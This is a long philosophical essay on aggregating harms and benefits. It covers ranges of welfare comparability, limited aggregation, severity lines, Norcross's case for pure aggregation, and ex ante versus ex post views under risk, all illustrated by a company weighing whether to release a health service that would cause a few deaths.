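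Another objection is that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. If we can't tell whether k is 1 or 1.1, we can hardly know that 1.5 is possible and 1.51 is not. Sen mentions "fuzzy" versions of the model, which could let the range fade out instead of ending abruptly. The objection matters little in the release decision, because the restricted release comes out best for any range between 0.14 and 1.79. It would matter much more if the company's range ended close to 1.8.

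### When no option wins throughout

Suppose the company can't enforce the restrictions, so it must either release the service fully or hold it back. If k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, neither option is better across the whole range. There are several ways to choose between them, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

A company that looks only at the worst case will hold the service back, because a full release could net −300. A company that wants to limit how far its choice could fall short of the best one will release the service, because releasing falls short by at most 300, when k is 0.5, while holding back could fall short by 700, when k is 1.5. The average also favours release if every value in the range is equally likely, since k is then 1 on average and the full release nets +200. All three methods use the same range, so the company needs some other reason to choose between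 them.

Whether it makes sense to average depends on why the range exists. According to Pivato, k may have a true value that we don't know, or it may have no true value, in which case the range contains everything there is to know. Pivato compares this to asking which of two distant events happened first. In classical physics there is always an answer, even if our instruments are too poor to find it, but in special relativity some pairs of events are so far apart in space and so close in time that neither happened before the other.

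If k has a true value that we don't know, we can try to learn more about it. Roberts points out that when comparisons are meaningful but unavailable, we can estimate some of the missing information. We can also assign probabilities, as Pivato does in a version of the model that treats the measure of well-being as a random variable, which leads to a variant of Harsanyi's theorem. If k has no true value, the probabilities don't refer to anything. The company could still adopt the average as a policy, but it could not defend it as its best estimate of the facts.

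### Repeated choices

A series of choices between unranked options can go badly wrong, even though each choice may seem harmless. Suppose the company is still planning, can't enforce restrictions, and intends a full release. It switches to holding back, which is no worse according to its range. A new team then proposes a poorer version of the service. Each of the 10 million users would gain 0.00009 healthy life-years instead of 0.0001, and the same 20 people would die but lose 41 years each instead of 40. This version nets 900k − 820, which ranges from −370 to +530, so it is unranked against holding back, and the company switches again. Everyone the service affects is now worse off than under the original plan, although the company never switched to an option worse than the one before it.

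The company can prevent this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already given up. But its choice between holding back and the poorer version would depend on which plans it considered earlier, even though those plans may no longer matter to anyone. Alternatively, it can choose one value of k within the range and use it every time. If it sets k at 1, it will never switch from the original plan to holding back, because the original plan nets +200. Using a fixed value keeps its choices consistent, even if the company doesn't believe that value is the true one.

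A fixed number also helps when separate teams make separate decisions. Suppose the company has two more services, each of which would give 4 million users 53 minutes of health. One would kill 12 people and the other eight, and each death would again take away 40 healthy life-years. The net benefit is 400k − 480 for the first service and 400k − 320 for the second, so both are unranked against holding back. One team releases the service that kills 12, and another team holds back the one that kills eight. The reverse choices would have given the same number of users the same benefit with four fewer deaths. This could not have happened if both teams had used the same value of k, because any value high enough to justify the first service also justifies the second.

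## Severity lines: when many small benefits may not outweigh a grave harm

Using one value of k for every decision assumes that some number of 53-minute gains can make up for a death. Many people deny this. The best-known example comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. During a World Cup match, equipment in a television station's transmitter room falls on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Waiting would not make his injury worse, but the shocks would continue. Scanlon thinks we should free him now, however many people are watching.

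Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of claims. A person's claim is a moral reason for others to spare her a harm or give her a benefit, and it is stronger when she has more at stake. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) distinguishes three views. Under pure aggregation, we add up all the claims, so we should leave Jones where he is if enough people are watching. Under anti-aggregation, we satisfy the strongest single claim. We would then free Jones, but we would also save one life rather than save a billion people from paralysis, which is why Tomlin finds this view the least plausible of the three. Under limited aggregation, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, because paralysis is serious enough to count against death. We would still free Jones, because missing 15 minutes of football is too minor to count against his pain.

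Better measurement of welfare would not settle whether to free Jones. Suppose we knew that an hour of shocks is exactly a million times as bad for him as the interruption is for each viewer. Under pure aggregation, we should free him if fewer than a million people are watching and leave him if more are. Someone who would free him either way can accept the ratio and deny only that we should add the viewers' losses together and weigh the total against his. She still gives those losses some weight, which she would not do if she set k at 0 in every decision. If nobody were hurt, she would rather spare a million viewers an interruption than spare a hundred.

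Her view fits poorly with results from social choice theory. When we can compare both levels and units of welfare, only the sum and leximin meet the usual conditions. The sum is pure aggregation, and leximin is close to anti-aggregation, although it gives priority to the worst off rather than to those with the most at stake. Anyone who wants something in between has to give up one of the conditions. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that his treatment of the problem was the part of his book that "seemed to me least satisfactory".

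### Claims strong enough to count

The most influential precise version of limited aggregation is the one that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim. It is stronger the more our help would raise her welfare, and the worse off she would be without it. Two claims compete if we cannot satisfy both. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it, and we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total strength of claims that count. If a claim has strength s, and its strongest competitor has strength S, it counts when

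s ≥ r × S

where r is some fraction. To see how this works, let r be one tenth, and give a claim against death a strength of 100, a claim against a severe impairment 11, and a claim against a mild impairment 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the relations that Tomlin uses. Severe impairments count against death, and ten of them outweigh it. Mild impairments count against severe ones, and ten of them outweigh one. But mild impairments do not count against death, so no number of them can outweigh it.

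*Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) offers a reason why the strength of the competing claim should matter. It proposes that we count a person's claim if and only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it before the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Because this test considers people one at a time, a headache doesn't count against a life whether one person has it or a billion do.

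### Circles and blocked roads

Suppose that we can help only one of three groups.

| Group | Claims | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person facing death | 100 |
| B | 10 people facing severe impairment | 110 |
| C | 100 people facing mild impairment | 120 |

If we compare the groups two at a time, we should save B rather than A, and C rather than B, but A rather than C, because C's claims don't count against a death. These verdicts form a cycle. The philosopher Alastair Norcross raised this objection and a second one, which *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) adapts. Suppose all three groups need help. A's claim against death rules out C's claims, so we set off to save B. Then a boulder blocks the road to A. We were never going to A, but C's claims now count and outweigh B's, so we should go to C instead.

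Voorhoeve and the philosopher Frances Kamm reply that what it means to help group C depends on whether the dying person can be saved. Letting her die to help people facing mild impairments would be disrespectful to her, but letting her die to help people facing severe impairments would not. If nobody can save her, helping C is no longer disrespectful to her. The circle disappears if "helping C instead of saving a life" and "helping C when there is no life to save" are different options.

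Tomlin finds this reply convincing, and points out that utilitarians need a similar one. Suppose we must give a prize to one of three candidates. The public would be happiest if Ada won, less happy with Ben and least happy with Cal, but Cal would be wretched if he lost to Ada, though not if he lost to Ben. Considering two candidates at a time, a utilitarian should choose Ada over Ben, Ben over Cal and Cal over Ada. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with cyclic choices fails. The reply is also risky because we could remove the cycles from any view, however silly, by describing the options finely enough. It therefore needs an account of disrespect that does more than repeat the verdicts.

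### Adding the same thing to both sides

Tomlin's own objection uses only two groups. Group A starts with one person facing death, and group B starts with ten people facing severe impairment. Ten people facing mild impairment then join each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death: 100 | 10 severe impairments: 110 |
| Added | 10 mild impairments, which count against severe ones: 12 | 10 mild impairments, which do not count against death: 0 |
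| Total | 112 | 110 |

Adding the same claims to both sides has changed whom we should save from B to A. If B had started further ahead, we could have produced the same change by adding more people to each group. The additions need not be equal. With nine new people in A and a billion in B, A still wins, by 110.8 to 110. Appealing to respect doesn't justify this change. We were ready to let the person in A die to help the ten in B, and it is hard to see why doing so becomes disrespectful when we could also help a billion others.

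A defender could instead measure every claim against the strongest claim on either side. The mild impairments then drop out of both groups, and B wins as before. But Tomlin has another case against this version. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. It heads for the 100 because their claims total 120 and the other group's total 110. The crew then learns by radio that someone in the larger group is also dying. The mild impairments no longer count, so that group's total falls to 100. Under this version, the crew should now turn around, even though it has only learned that the group includes someone in greater danger.

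Tomlin tries two further rules and finds similar problems with both. If we measure claims in different groups against different standards, we may treat equal claims unequally. If we use one standard for all groups, adding a claim to a group can raise the standard and so count against that group. Tomlin accepted limited aggregation before working out these cases, then gave it up, at least in this form.

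He also doubts that the view applies to most decisions about health care. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. It could perform two life-saving operations at $500,000 each, or give a billion people a headache pill at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could afford to treat any two of these people, so no two of them compete for treatment, and Voorhoeve's rule, as stated, does not apply. The release decision is different, because the company cannot give users the service without causing the deaths.

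### Cancelling and matching

The philosopher Victor Tadros responded to Tomlin by changing what it means for a claim not to count. According to his *Localized Restricted Aggregation*, small harms that cannot count against saving someone from a much larger one can still offset other reasons for saving that person. In Tomlin's first case, the ten mild impairments in B cannot count against the death in A, but they can offset the ten mild impairments in A. This leaves one death against ten severe impairments, and B wins, as it did at the start.

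This is a natural repair, but it lets trivial claims affect the decision again. Tomlin's main worry is that the decision to save one life, or hundreds of thousands, could depend on whether one person has a mild headache. If other serious claims exactly balance the deaths, a headache on one side can break the tie. Many people are drawn to limited aggregation because they think headaches should have no influence when lives are at stake.

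The repair also requires us to decide which claims to weigh against each other, and Joe Horton argued in 2018 that there is no good way to decide this. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) restates his argument using a scale on which each harm is twice as bad as the one below it. A claim counts against harms up to two levels above it, so a lost limb counts against a death but a lost finger does not.

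| Group | Claims | Strength of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 death | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 lost limbs | 2 | 10 |
| C | 100 cases of paraplegia | 4 | 400 |
| D | 1,000 lost fingers | 1 | 1,000 |

We should save B rather than A, and D rather than C. Suppose the groups are in hospital wards, the hospital merges A with C and B with D, and we can save only one of the merged wards.

We might compare the five lost limbs (B) with the one death (A), which they outweigh, and then the 1,000 lost fingers (D) with the 100 cases of paraplegia (C), which they also outweigh. The ward with B and D then wins. But if we had compared only A with D, A would have won easily. Adding C to A and B to D reverses that decision, even though A's side gained more claims than D's, and graver ones. If we avoid this reversal by saving A and C, we have merged two wards that lost their separate comparisons into one that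 wins.

Hart thinks the first result is fatal and the second is acceptable. He points out that every form of limited aggregation must allow some surprising results when groups merge. If we pair the groups differently, A beats D and C beats B, so A and C win from the start. Groups can also interact, just as a team with the better player in every position can still lose to a team whose players work well together.

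Hart proposes matching each claim with the claim closest to it in strength that it counts against or that counts against it. In the merged wards, we match the lost limbs with the paraplegia. Nothing is left that can outweigh the death, so we save A and C. This also deals with Tomlin's equal additions, because mild impairments match other mild impairments. Hart argues that matching treats people with more respect, because if we can't save someone from paraplegia, it is better to tell her that we are saving others from something nearly as bad than that we are saving their fingers.

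Horton gives another example against merging. There are two pairs of buttons, A or B and C or D, and we may press one in each pair. If our arms are long enough to press two at once, we seem to face a single choice and should press A and C. If they are slightly too short, we face two choices and should press B and then D. Hart answers that the length of our arms is irrelevant. These are two separate choices because pressing B leaves us free to press either C or D. In the merged wards, saving B means giving up C.

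That seems right about the buttons, but it has an odd result when someone can choose how to link decisions. A hospital that keeps its wards separate should save B and D, but merging the wards can make it right to save A and C instead, although no patient's condition has changed.

### A line that stays in one place

All these problems arise because a claim can count against one claim but not another. Liao and Lim avoid them by drawing a fixed severity line. Claims above the line count against all other claims, and we add them up according to their strength. Claims below it never count against claims above it.

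One proposal is to place the line using Liao's theory of fundamental conditions, which are the goods, capacities and options people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life. Basic activities include close relationships, gaining knowledge, creative work and enjoying beauty. Fundamental conditions include food, the ability to think and move about, and the option of having a social life. A good life doesn't have to include every basic activity, but it must include at least some. On this view, death, paralysis, the loss of a finger and a very bad case of flu are above the line, while liver spots, grazes, broken fingernails and hangovers are below it. A mild headache may be on either side, depending on whether it comes from a brain tumour or from eating ice cream too quickly.

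Suppose that group A is one person facing death, B is ten people who will lose both legs, and C is 100 people who will get liver spots. If ten such losses outweigh a death, we should save B before A, and either of them before C. This ranking isn't circular. If we can no longer reach A, C's claims still don't count against B's. If we add 100 people with liver spots to both A and B, neither total changes. The lifeboat crew never has to turn back, because the presence of a dying person doesn't move anyone else's claim below the severity line.

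Liao and Lim have to give up one of the judgements that made the relative version attractive to get this consistency. Many people think that mild impairments count against severe ones and severe ones against death, but that mild ones don't count against death. A fixed line can't allow all three judgements. If mild impairments are above the line, 100 of them outweigh a death, by 120 to 100. If they are below it, a billion of them can't outweigh one severe impairment. Liao and Lim allow for more than one line, but that doesn't help, because if death shares a category with severe impairment, and severe impairment shares one with mild impairment, then mild impairment is in the same category as death.

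Harms above the line can therefore be weighed against each other even when they are very unequal. Hart treats it as obvious that we should save one life rather than any number of fingers. But Liao and Lim put both the loss of a finger and very bad cases of flu above the line, so on their view enough of either would outweigh a life.

### Just above the line and just below it

It is also hard to say where the line is. Liao and Lim consider a series of cuts of equal depth and increasing length. If a one-inch cut is barely above the line and a 0.9-inch cut is barely below it, we should save one person from a one-inch cut rather than any number of people from 0.9-inch cuts. The philosopher David Lefkowitz dismissed fixed lines, arguing that any point we choose on a continuous scale of harms will be arbitrary.

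Liao and Lim answer that a tenth of an inch cannot be the only difference between the two cuts. If the longer one is above the line, it must threaten some basic function, perhaps because it damages a muscle or could lead to a dangerous infection. This is convincing for injuries that either destroy a function or leave it intact, but less convincing for functions that people lose gradually, such as mobility. Being unable to move at all differs in kind from being unable to dunk a basketball, but there are many slightly different conditions between the two, and the line has to fall somewhere among them.

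They also suggest that the line may be fuzzy. Perhaps cuts longer than 1.5 inches are definitely above it, cuts shorter than half an inch are definitely below it, and there is no answer for the rest. This avoids giving absolute priority to one cut over others that are almost the same, but it gives no guidance about cuts in the middle. Liao and Lim point out that the relative version has the same difficulty. If a ten-second headache does not count against a lifelong one and an hour-long headache does, there must be some point or fuzzy region in between where headaches start to count.

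Duration makes the line harder to draw. We should presumably save one person from lifelong paralysis rather than any number from a minute of it, although enough cases of five-year paralysis might outweigh the lifelong one. Liao and Lim suggest that the cause matters, so that a minute of sleep paralysis is below the line but a minute of paralysis from a rare congenital disease may be above it. Enough people with the disease could then outweigh one person paralysed for life, which is hard to accept if the minutes feel the same and do the same damage. Their better suggestion is that paralysis crosses the line once it lasts long enough to keep someone from basic activities.

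Below the line, Liao and Lim's preferred version permits us to satisfy minor claims but never requires it. We would not have to spare someone liver spots for life, even if doing so took no effort. If we could spare either five people or ten, we may choose the five. Suppose the company in the release decision fixed its service so that nobody died. The full release would then give 10 million people a total of 1,000 healthy life-years and harm no one. Under this version, the company would still have no obligation to release it, or to prefer it to a restricted release that gave 600.

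Liao and Lim considered requiring us to satisfy the larger group of minor claims when nothing graver is at stake, but found a difficulty. Suppose we can save Albert's life and spare five people liver spots, or save Betty's life and spare ten people liver spots. If the liver spots decide whom we save, Albert loses any chance of survival because of something trivial, which Kamm considers unfair. If they don't, then ten cases of liver spots outweigh five when nobody is dying, but not when one life is at stake on each side. Adding equal claims to both sides has then changed the verdict again, which the fixed line was supposed to prevent. Both options have drawbacks, but I think most people would rather let the liver spots break the tie than say we have no duty to prevent minor harms when we could do so without sacrificing anything.

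### The case for always adding up

Defenders of pure aggregation can admit that it is wrong to leave Jones under the transmitter for a few thousand viewers, but they need to show that some number of viewers would justify it. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues for this kind of conclusion. Many sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, although a break is worse than a sprain. Similarly, enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain. For every harm short of the worst, there seems to be a graver one that enough cases of the lesser harm could outweigh. So one death is less bad than some number of mutilations, those are less bad than a larger number of somewhat lesser harms, and so on down to headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive, one death is less bad than some number of headaches.

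We can put numbers on such a chain in healthy life-years. Suppose the result is worse whenever we halve the loss and triple the number of people who suffer it. One person losing 40 years is then less bad than three people losing 20 each, which is less bad than nine losing ten each. After 19 steps, we reach about 1.2 billion people losing 40 minutes each, which is worse than the one death we started with.

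Someone who believes in a fixed line has to reject one of the steps, though each is hard to reject. If the line is at five days, they must reject the step where the loss falls from about seven days to three and a half. They must then hold that sparing one person a week's loss is more important than sparing a billion people half a week's. Norcross also considers breaking the chain at the top, by saying that a death is worse than any number of lesser harms. That would imply that one person's death is worse than every sentient being in the universe suffering severe mutilation.

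On the relative version, no step fails, because a loss half as serious as another is serious enough to count against it. But the steps together don't establish how the first loss compares with the last. Norcross thinks we should be much surer that "better than" carries over from step to step than that no number of headaches is worse than a death. Liao and Lim don't have to deny that it carries over, because their view is about what we ought to do, not which outcome is better. Tomlin also thinks it much less troubling if "we ought to choose this over that" fails to carry over. This is a good answer to Norcross for anyone who thinks it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome, but his argument is addressed to consequentialists, who think that bringing about the best outcome is never wrong.

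However, the chain shows only that some number of small losses outweighs a death. To justify a release, a company would also need to show that 500,000 or 3 million such losses are enough. If it takes small losses to 1.2 billion people to outweigh one death, neither the full nor the restricted release comes close to being justified.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept trading deaths for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, and the benefit of driving faster is convenience. Yet few people think the government must impose such a limit, and anyone who does has to explain why the government shouldn't lower it to 40 or 30, or ban private cars.

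Norcross examines eight possible differences between this policy and killing someone to cure headaches. One is that nobody knows whose deaths the higher limit causes. But a governor who bombs a ruined city to kill its few survivors acts just as wrongly if he doesn't know who they are as if he first has them listed by name. Another is that drivers accept the risk and benefit from the roads, but traffic also kills children who had no say, and its fumes kill people who never go near a car. A third is that the government only lets people die. Norcross replies with the case of Fred, who is carrying the only cure for a town's headaches and will miss his train if he stops to save a drowning baby. Most people think he must stop, however many headaches he could cure, even though he would only be letting the baby die if he went on.

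The speed limit is still a weaker example than it looks. Besides saving time, faster roads get some people to hospital sooner and bring others within reach of a job, and these benefits may be serious enough to count against deaths. The policy also gives each person a very small risk of death, whereas the baby will certainly drown, so the comparison depends partly on how we treat harms that are only probable. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) bases a second argument on risks of one in a million. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* argues that principles against adding up would forbid all action if we extended them to everyday risks.

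### Two deaths and six million users

If the company knows for certain who will die, both releases fail under both versions of limited aggregation. Missing 53 minutes of health matters less than a hangover, which Liao and Lim put below their line, and losing 40 healthy years is far above it. The restricted release therefore fails because of its two deaths, even though it came out 520 healthy life-years ahead on the plain sum. It would still fail if everyone in the world used it. On the relative version, if a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as the one it competes with, each user would have to gain about four healthy years for any of the gains to count.

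This verdict depends on every user gaining exactly 53 minutes. A real company would probably know only the average, and very different distributions of benefits can produce the same average. Suppose that under the restricted release, the service persuades 15 people to go to hospital in time, each of them gains 40 healthy years, and nobody else gains anything. The total is still 600 healthy life-years, but now 15 people have claims as strong as those of the two who die, so both versions support that release. The full release would save 25 people and kill 20, so the restricted release would be better. Before using a severity line, the company therefore needs to find out how many grave harms its service prevents, which it can't work out from the average benefit.

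The verdict also depends on what we treat as one decision. Suppose the company plans 1,000 services like the restricted one, each of which would kill two people and give the same 6 million users another 53 minutes of health. Every service fails if we judge it on its own. Together they would kill 2,000 people and give each user about five weeks of health. If a very bad case of flu is above the line, five weeks of health probably is too, and the gains of 600,000 healthy life-years would then outweigh the losses of 80,000.

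Tomlin mentions a similar problem in health care, where no minor ailment counts against a death but a lifetime of untreated minor ailments might. Tomlin suggests applying the view to the whole policy or series of decisions. Horton argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable answers when there are several decisions to make. In reply, Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) rejects the principles about choice over time that Horton relies on. Even if Wu is right, the company has to choose whether to judge the services separately or together. If it judges them together, it may approve the first service, and the two deaths that come with it, because of 999 others it has not yet built.

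## Severity lines when harm is a matter of chance

A company that releases a health service rarely knows in advance which users it will harm. Suppose that, as before, 20 users will die under the full release and two under the restricted one, but chance decides who they are. Each of the 10 million users of the full release has a 2-in-a-million chance of losing 40 healthy years. The expected loss is 0.00008 years, or 42 minutes, compared with a gain of 0.0001 years, or 53 minutes. Under the restricted release, the risk is one in 3 million and the expected loss is seven minutes. Both releases improve the prospects of everyone who uses the service.

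Limited aggregation now gives two answers. If we judge ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, no user has a claim against either release. If we judge ex post, by what happens to people in the end, some people lose 40 years so that others can gain 53 minutes each, and both releases still fail.

*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk 2024) describes the two views. On the ex ante view, we compare how much worse each person's prospects are under one option than under the other, and minimise the total of these expected harms, leaving out any that are too small to count against the greatest expected harm on the other side. On the ex post view, we decide which harms count in each possible outcome, and then minimise the expected total. The full release makes no user's prospects worse than holding back does, so its expected harm on the ex ante view is zero. On the ex post view,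 whichever 20 users die, their deaths stop the others' minutes from counting, so the expected total is 800 healthy life-years lost for the full release and zero for holding back.

The ex ante view still ranks the restricted release above the full one. The 4 million people whom the restrictions exclude would each miss a net gain of 11 minutes, but the other 6 million would each be 35 minutes better off because the service is safer.

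### Known and unknown victims

The ex ante view appeals to people who think an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. The company could truthfully tell every user that the release was a good bet for them. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, asks why that should matter to someone who ends up dying. In his example, a billion people have swallowed a poison that will give them a headache and then kill them. We can make a billion vials of an antidote that saves lives but leaves the headache, or a billion minus one vials of an antidote that also cures the headache. A roulette wheel then determines who gets the vials. A one-in-a-billion risk of death may be worth taking to avoid a headache, so the ex ante view allows the second antidote, although one person is certain to die. Dougherty finds this unacceptable, and the full release has the same structure.

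A more common objection is that the ex ante view favours identified victims over statistical ones. In an example from *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024), a lottery will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers, and we can save either those 800 or a Californian named Ted. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which seems too small to count against Ted's certain death, so on the usual ex ante view we should save Ted. By the same reasoning, we should save Ted's left hand rather than the lives of a trillion people, if a lottery will pick them from a large enough population.

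In the release decision, the view would forbid a full release that killed one known user but permit one that killed 24 unknown users, because each user's expected loss reaches 53 minutes only at 25 deaths. It also gives the company a reason not to find out who would die, since finding out could make the release impermissible.

The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends ex ante claims, replies that they are only one part of morality, and that we also have reason to promote people's welfare whoever they are. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, objects that if this reason can override ex ante claims, enough headaches will again outweigh a life. Francis points out that if we limited this reason so that no number of headaches could outweigh a death, we would have a complete account of limited aggregation under risk and would no longer need ex ante claims.

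### When it is uncertain whether anyone will die

The ex post view gives a clear answer when we know that 20 people will die but not who. It is much harder to apply when we don't know whether anyone will die. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, considers three versions. One judges an action by its actual result, which we don't know when we have to decide. Another considers the claim of the person with the most at stake, discounted by the chance that anyone will be harmed. If that chance is small enough, the claim may be too weak to count against a sore throat, even if the harm would strike a million people at once.

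Under the version that Steuwer takes most seriously, we consider everybody's claims in each possible state of the world. We then have to decide whether a claim in one state can stop a claim in another from counting, and Steuwer argues that either answer causes problems.

Suppose Anne is trapped in a mine and is almost certainly alive, and we could use the money for her rescue to cure many sore throats. If we compare claims only within each state, the sore throats count in the unlikely state where Anne is already dead, because nothing competes with them there. Even after we discount them for that state's low probability, enough sore throats will outweigh Anne's life. Since no real rescue is certain to succeed, the ban on adding up small benefits would have almost no effect in practice. The same thing happens in the release decision, where no number of users can justify the restricted release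 if its two deaths are certain, but 80 million are enough if there is a 1% chance that nobody will die.

If we compare claims across states instead, the slightest chance that Anne is alive stops us from treating any number of people for moderate chronic pain. We could avoid this by discounting claims for their probability before comparing them. But suppose that a ship with 10,000 people on board is sinking, and there is a 50% chance that one of them is still alive, though we don't know who. Each person's claim then shrinks to a 20,000th of its full strength, and small benefits to other people may take priority. If we knew which person might be alive, we would attempt the rescue. With this discounting, the ex post view favours identified victims, which its defenders wanted to avoid.

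They could say that it makes no difference which passenger is alive, so we should treat all 10,000 possibilities as one. Steuwer replies that this fails if each passenger faces a different harm, from losing a limb to dying. If we describe them all as facing at least the loss of a limb, we ignore the worse harms, and they can end up with less protection than a named person who would lose only slightly more than a limb.

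Steuwer concludes that this strengthens the case for the ex ante view. That seems right for rescues with uncertain results. The argument does not help with a release in which we know that 20 people will die, because the ex post claims then favour holding back the release, whichever users die.

### A small chance of very many deaths

Francis's main example is a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1-in-10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers will die. Removing that risk would prevent 800 deaths on average. The usual ex ante view favours saving the Texans because each New Yorker's risk is tiny, and many ex post views do too because probably no New Yorker will die.

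Francis argues that we should save the New Yorkers. We should save the 800 lottery victims rather than Ted, so a 1-in-10,000 risk of death must count against certain death. Francis also assumes that the strength of someone's claim, and whether it counts, cannot depend on how many other people share it or on whether their fates are linked. Otherwise we would be weighing groups instead of individuals, which is what opponents of adding up claims usually object to. So a New Yorker's claim must still count when the lottery kills either everybody or nobody.

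The same assumption causes trouble for the ex post view. Suppose that 99 million people, including Bill, each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger. On the ex post view, the broken fingers don't count, because somebody will almost certainly die. If Bill were the only ticket holder, the broken fingers clearly would count, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital although this puts pedestrians at a small risk of death. Yet Bill's risk of death is one in 100 million whether or not anyone else holds a ticket.

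A small risk of death must therefore give someone a claim that is strong enough to count against certain death, but too weak to stop a broken finger from counting. Francis explains how this is possible by distinguishing three possible meanings of the strength of a claim. The table gives them in healthy life-years, assuming that a person who dies loses 40.

| Claim against | What it adds to the total | Ability to count against graver claims | Ability to stop lesser claims from counting |
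|---|---|---|---|
| Certain death | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A 1-in-10,000 risk of death | 0.004 | 40 | 0.004 |
| Certain loss of a week's health | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The middle column depends on the worst that could happen to the person, and the other two columns depend on her expected loss. Enough people with a small risk of death can then outweigh someone who is certain to die, and a week's illness counts against the small risk but not against certain death.

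This view permits both releases, since no user has an overall claim against them. It also implies that if one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we help, and everyone in Texas will otherwise have a migraine, we should prevent the migraines if Texas has enough people. Many people will dislike this result, and Horton thinks that any view with it no longer counts as limited aggregation. Francis answers with the case of in-flight entertainment. These systems make up 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, so if air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people think that we must therefore stop making them. But if production instead leaked a chemical sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, it would seem much more plausible that we must stop.

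I think this shows that people react differently to the two cases, but not that they should. We may tolerate the pollution only because we can't picture its victims. Francis accepts that someone still unconvinced could reject the assumption about individual claims, but they would then need another reason for refusing to weigh the sum of many headaches against a life.

### How much risk must one person bear?

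Lazar starts from four judgements that a theory of risk should respect:

- Small risks of death to many people can outweigh a large risk of death to one.
- No number of headaches can outweigh a high enough risk that a particular person will die.
- Enough headaches can outweigh a very low risk of death.
- They may still do so when we take many such risks and somebody will almost certainly die.

The ex ante view conflicts with the first judgement and the ex post view with the last, so Lazar combines them by asking how much risk a person would have to accept for the sake of others. Most of us think someone must put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so she can't complain if we save the stranger instead of curing her. Similarly, a person has a claim against a risk only if she would not be required to bear it to prevent the expected harm to everyone on the other side. That total excludes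 harms too slight to count against her risk. In Lazar's final version, the relevant expected harms on the other side also override a claim if they outweigh it, so one person's 50% risk of death does not take priority over ten expected deaths among millions of people.

Suppose the 20 deaths from the full release fall at random on 10 million people who don't use the service. Lazar thinks that someone must accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent 9 million headaches. A non-user would then presumably have to accept a 2-in-a-million risk so that 10 million people can each gain 53 minutes. A user would certainly have to give up 53 minutes to prevent 20 deaths. Neither group has a claim, so the company may maximise expected welfare, and the full release beats holding back by 200 healthy life-years. Lazar's severity line protects people only when their own risk is high, so a product that spreads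 small risks over millions of people would be judged almost entirely by the sum of expected welfare.

Kowalczyk warns that hybrid views may inherit the problems of both sides and lack a single rationale, and offers a puzzle in which it is hard to satisfy both sides. Without our medicine, one person will die on island A, 1,000 people will each lose an arm on island B, and a million will each lose a finger on island C. Our ship is in thick fog between two of the islands, and the three rows of the table are equally likely.

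| Nearer island | More remote island | Which to save under limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 death | B: 1,000 arms | B |
| B: 1,000 arms | C: 1 million fingers | C |
| C: 1 million fingers | A: 1 death | A |

We should save the more remote island in every row, so it seems we should head for it without waiting for the fog to clear. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever way we go, and the longer trip means a stressful delay, so everyone would prefer us to head for the nearer island. We have to give up either the principle that we should do what would be right in every possible state, or the principle that we should not choose an option that gives everyone worse prospects.

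The puzzle depends on the circle in the last column. A fixed severity line never produces such circles, so it avoids the puzzle. But it does not resolve the conflict over the full release. It requires the company to hold the service back whichever users die, even though the release improves every user's prospects.

### Repeating a small gamble

People often take tiny risks with each other's lives for small benefits, as when they drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway. Dougherty argues that we can't accept such risks and also hold that it is wrong to cure headaches, however many, instead of saving a life. Suppose someone has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save her but leaves her with a headache. Another will almost certainly save her and cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If we may give her the second antidote, we may presumably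 give it to the next person, and the next. After enough repetitions, about one person in every billion will almost certainly have died so that the rest could avoid a headache.

Parfit thought that we should not ignore a tiny chance when we take it a very large number of times. Dougherty replies that the risks are independent, so if I wonder whether I left the gas on, it doesn't matter how often I have failed to check before. If all the small conveniences together are not worth all the risks, then no single convenience is worth its own risk.

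Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, finds that the claim "We may give the antidote to each person" is ambiguous in the argument. It can mean that each act is permissible, or that it is permissible to do them all, and the first does not imply the second. Lazar suggests that defenders of the ex post view could similarly treat a single act differently from a series, but doubts that this will work. Wu argues that Horton's related challenge does not depend on risk, because the same difficulty arises when we combine decisions whose outcomes are certain.

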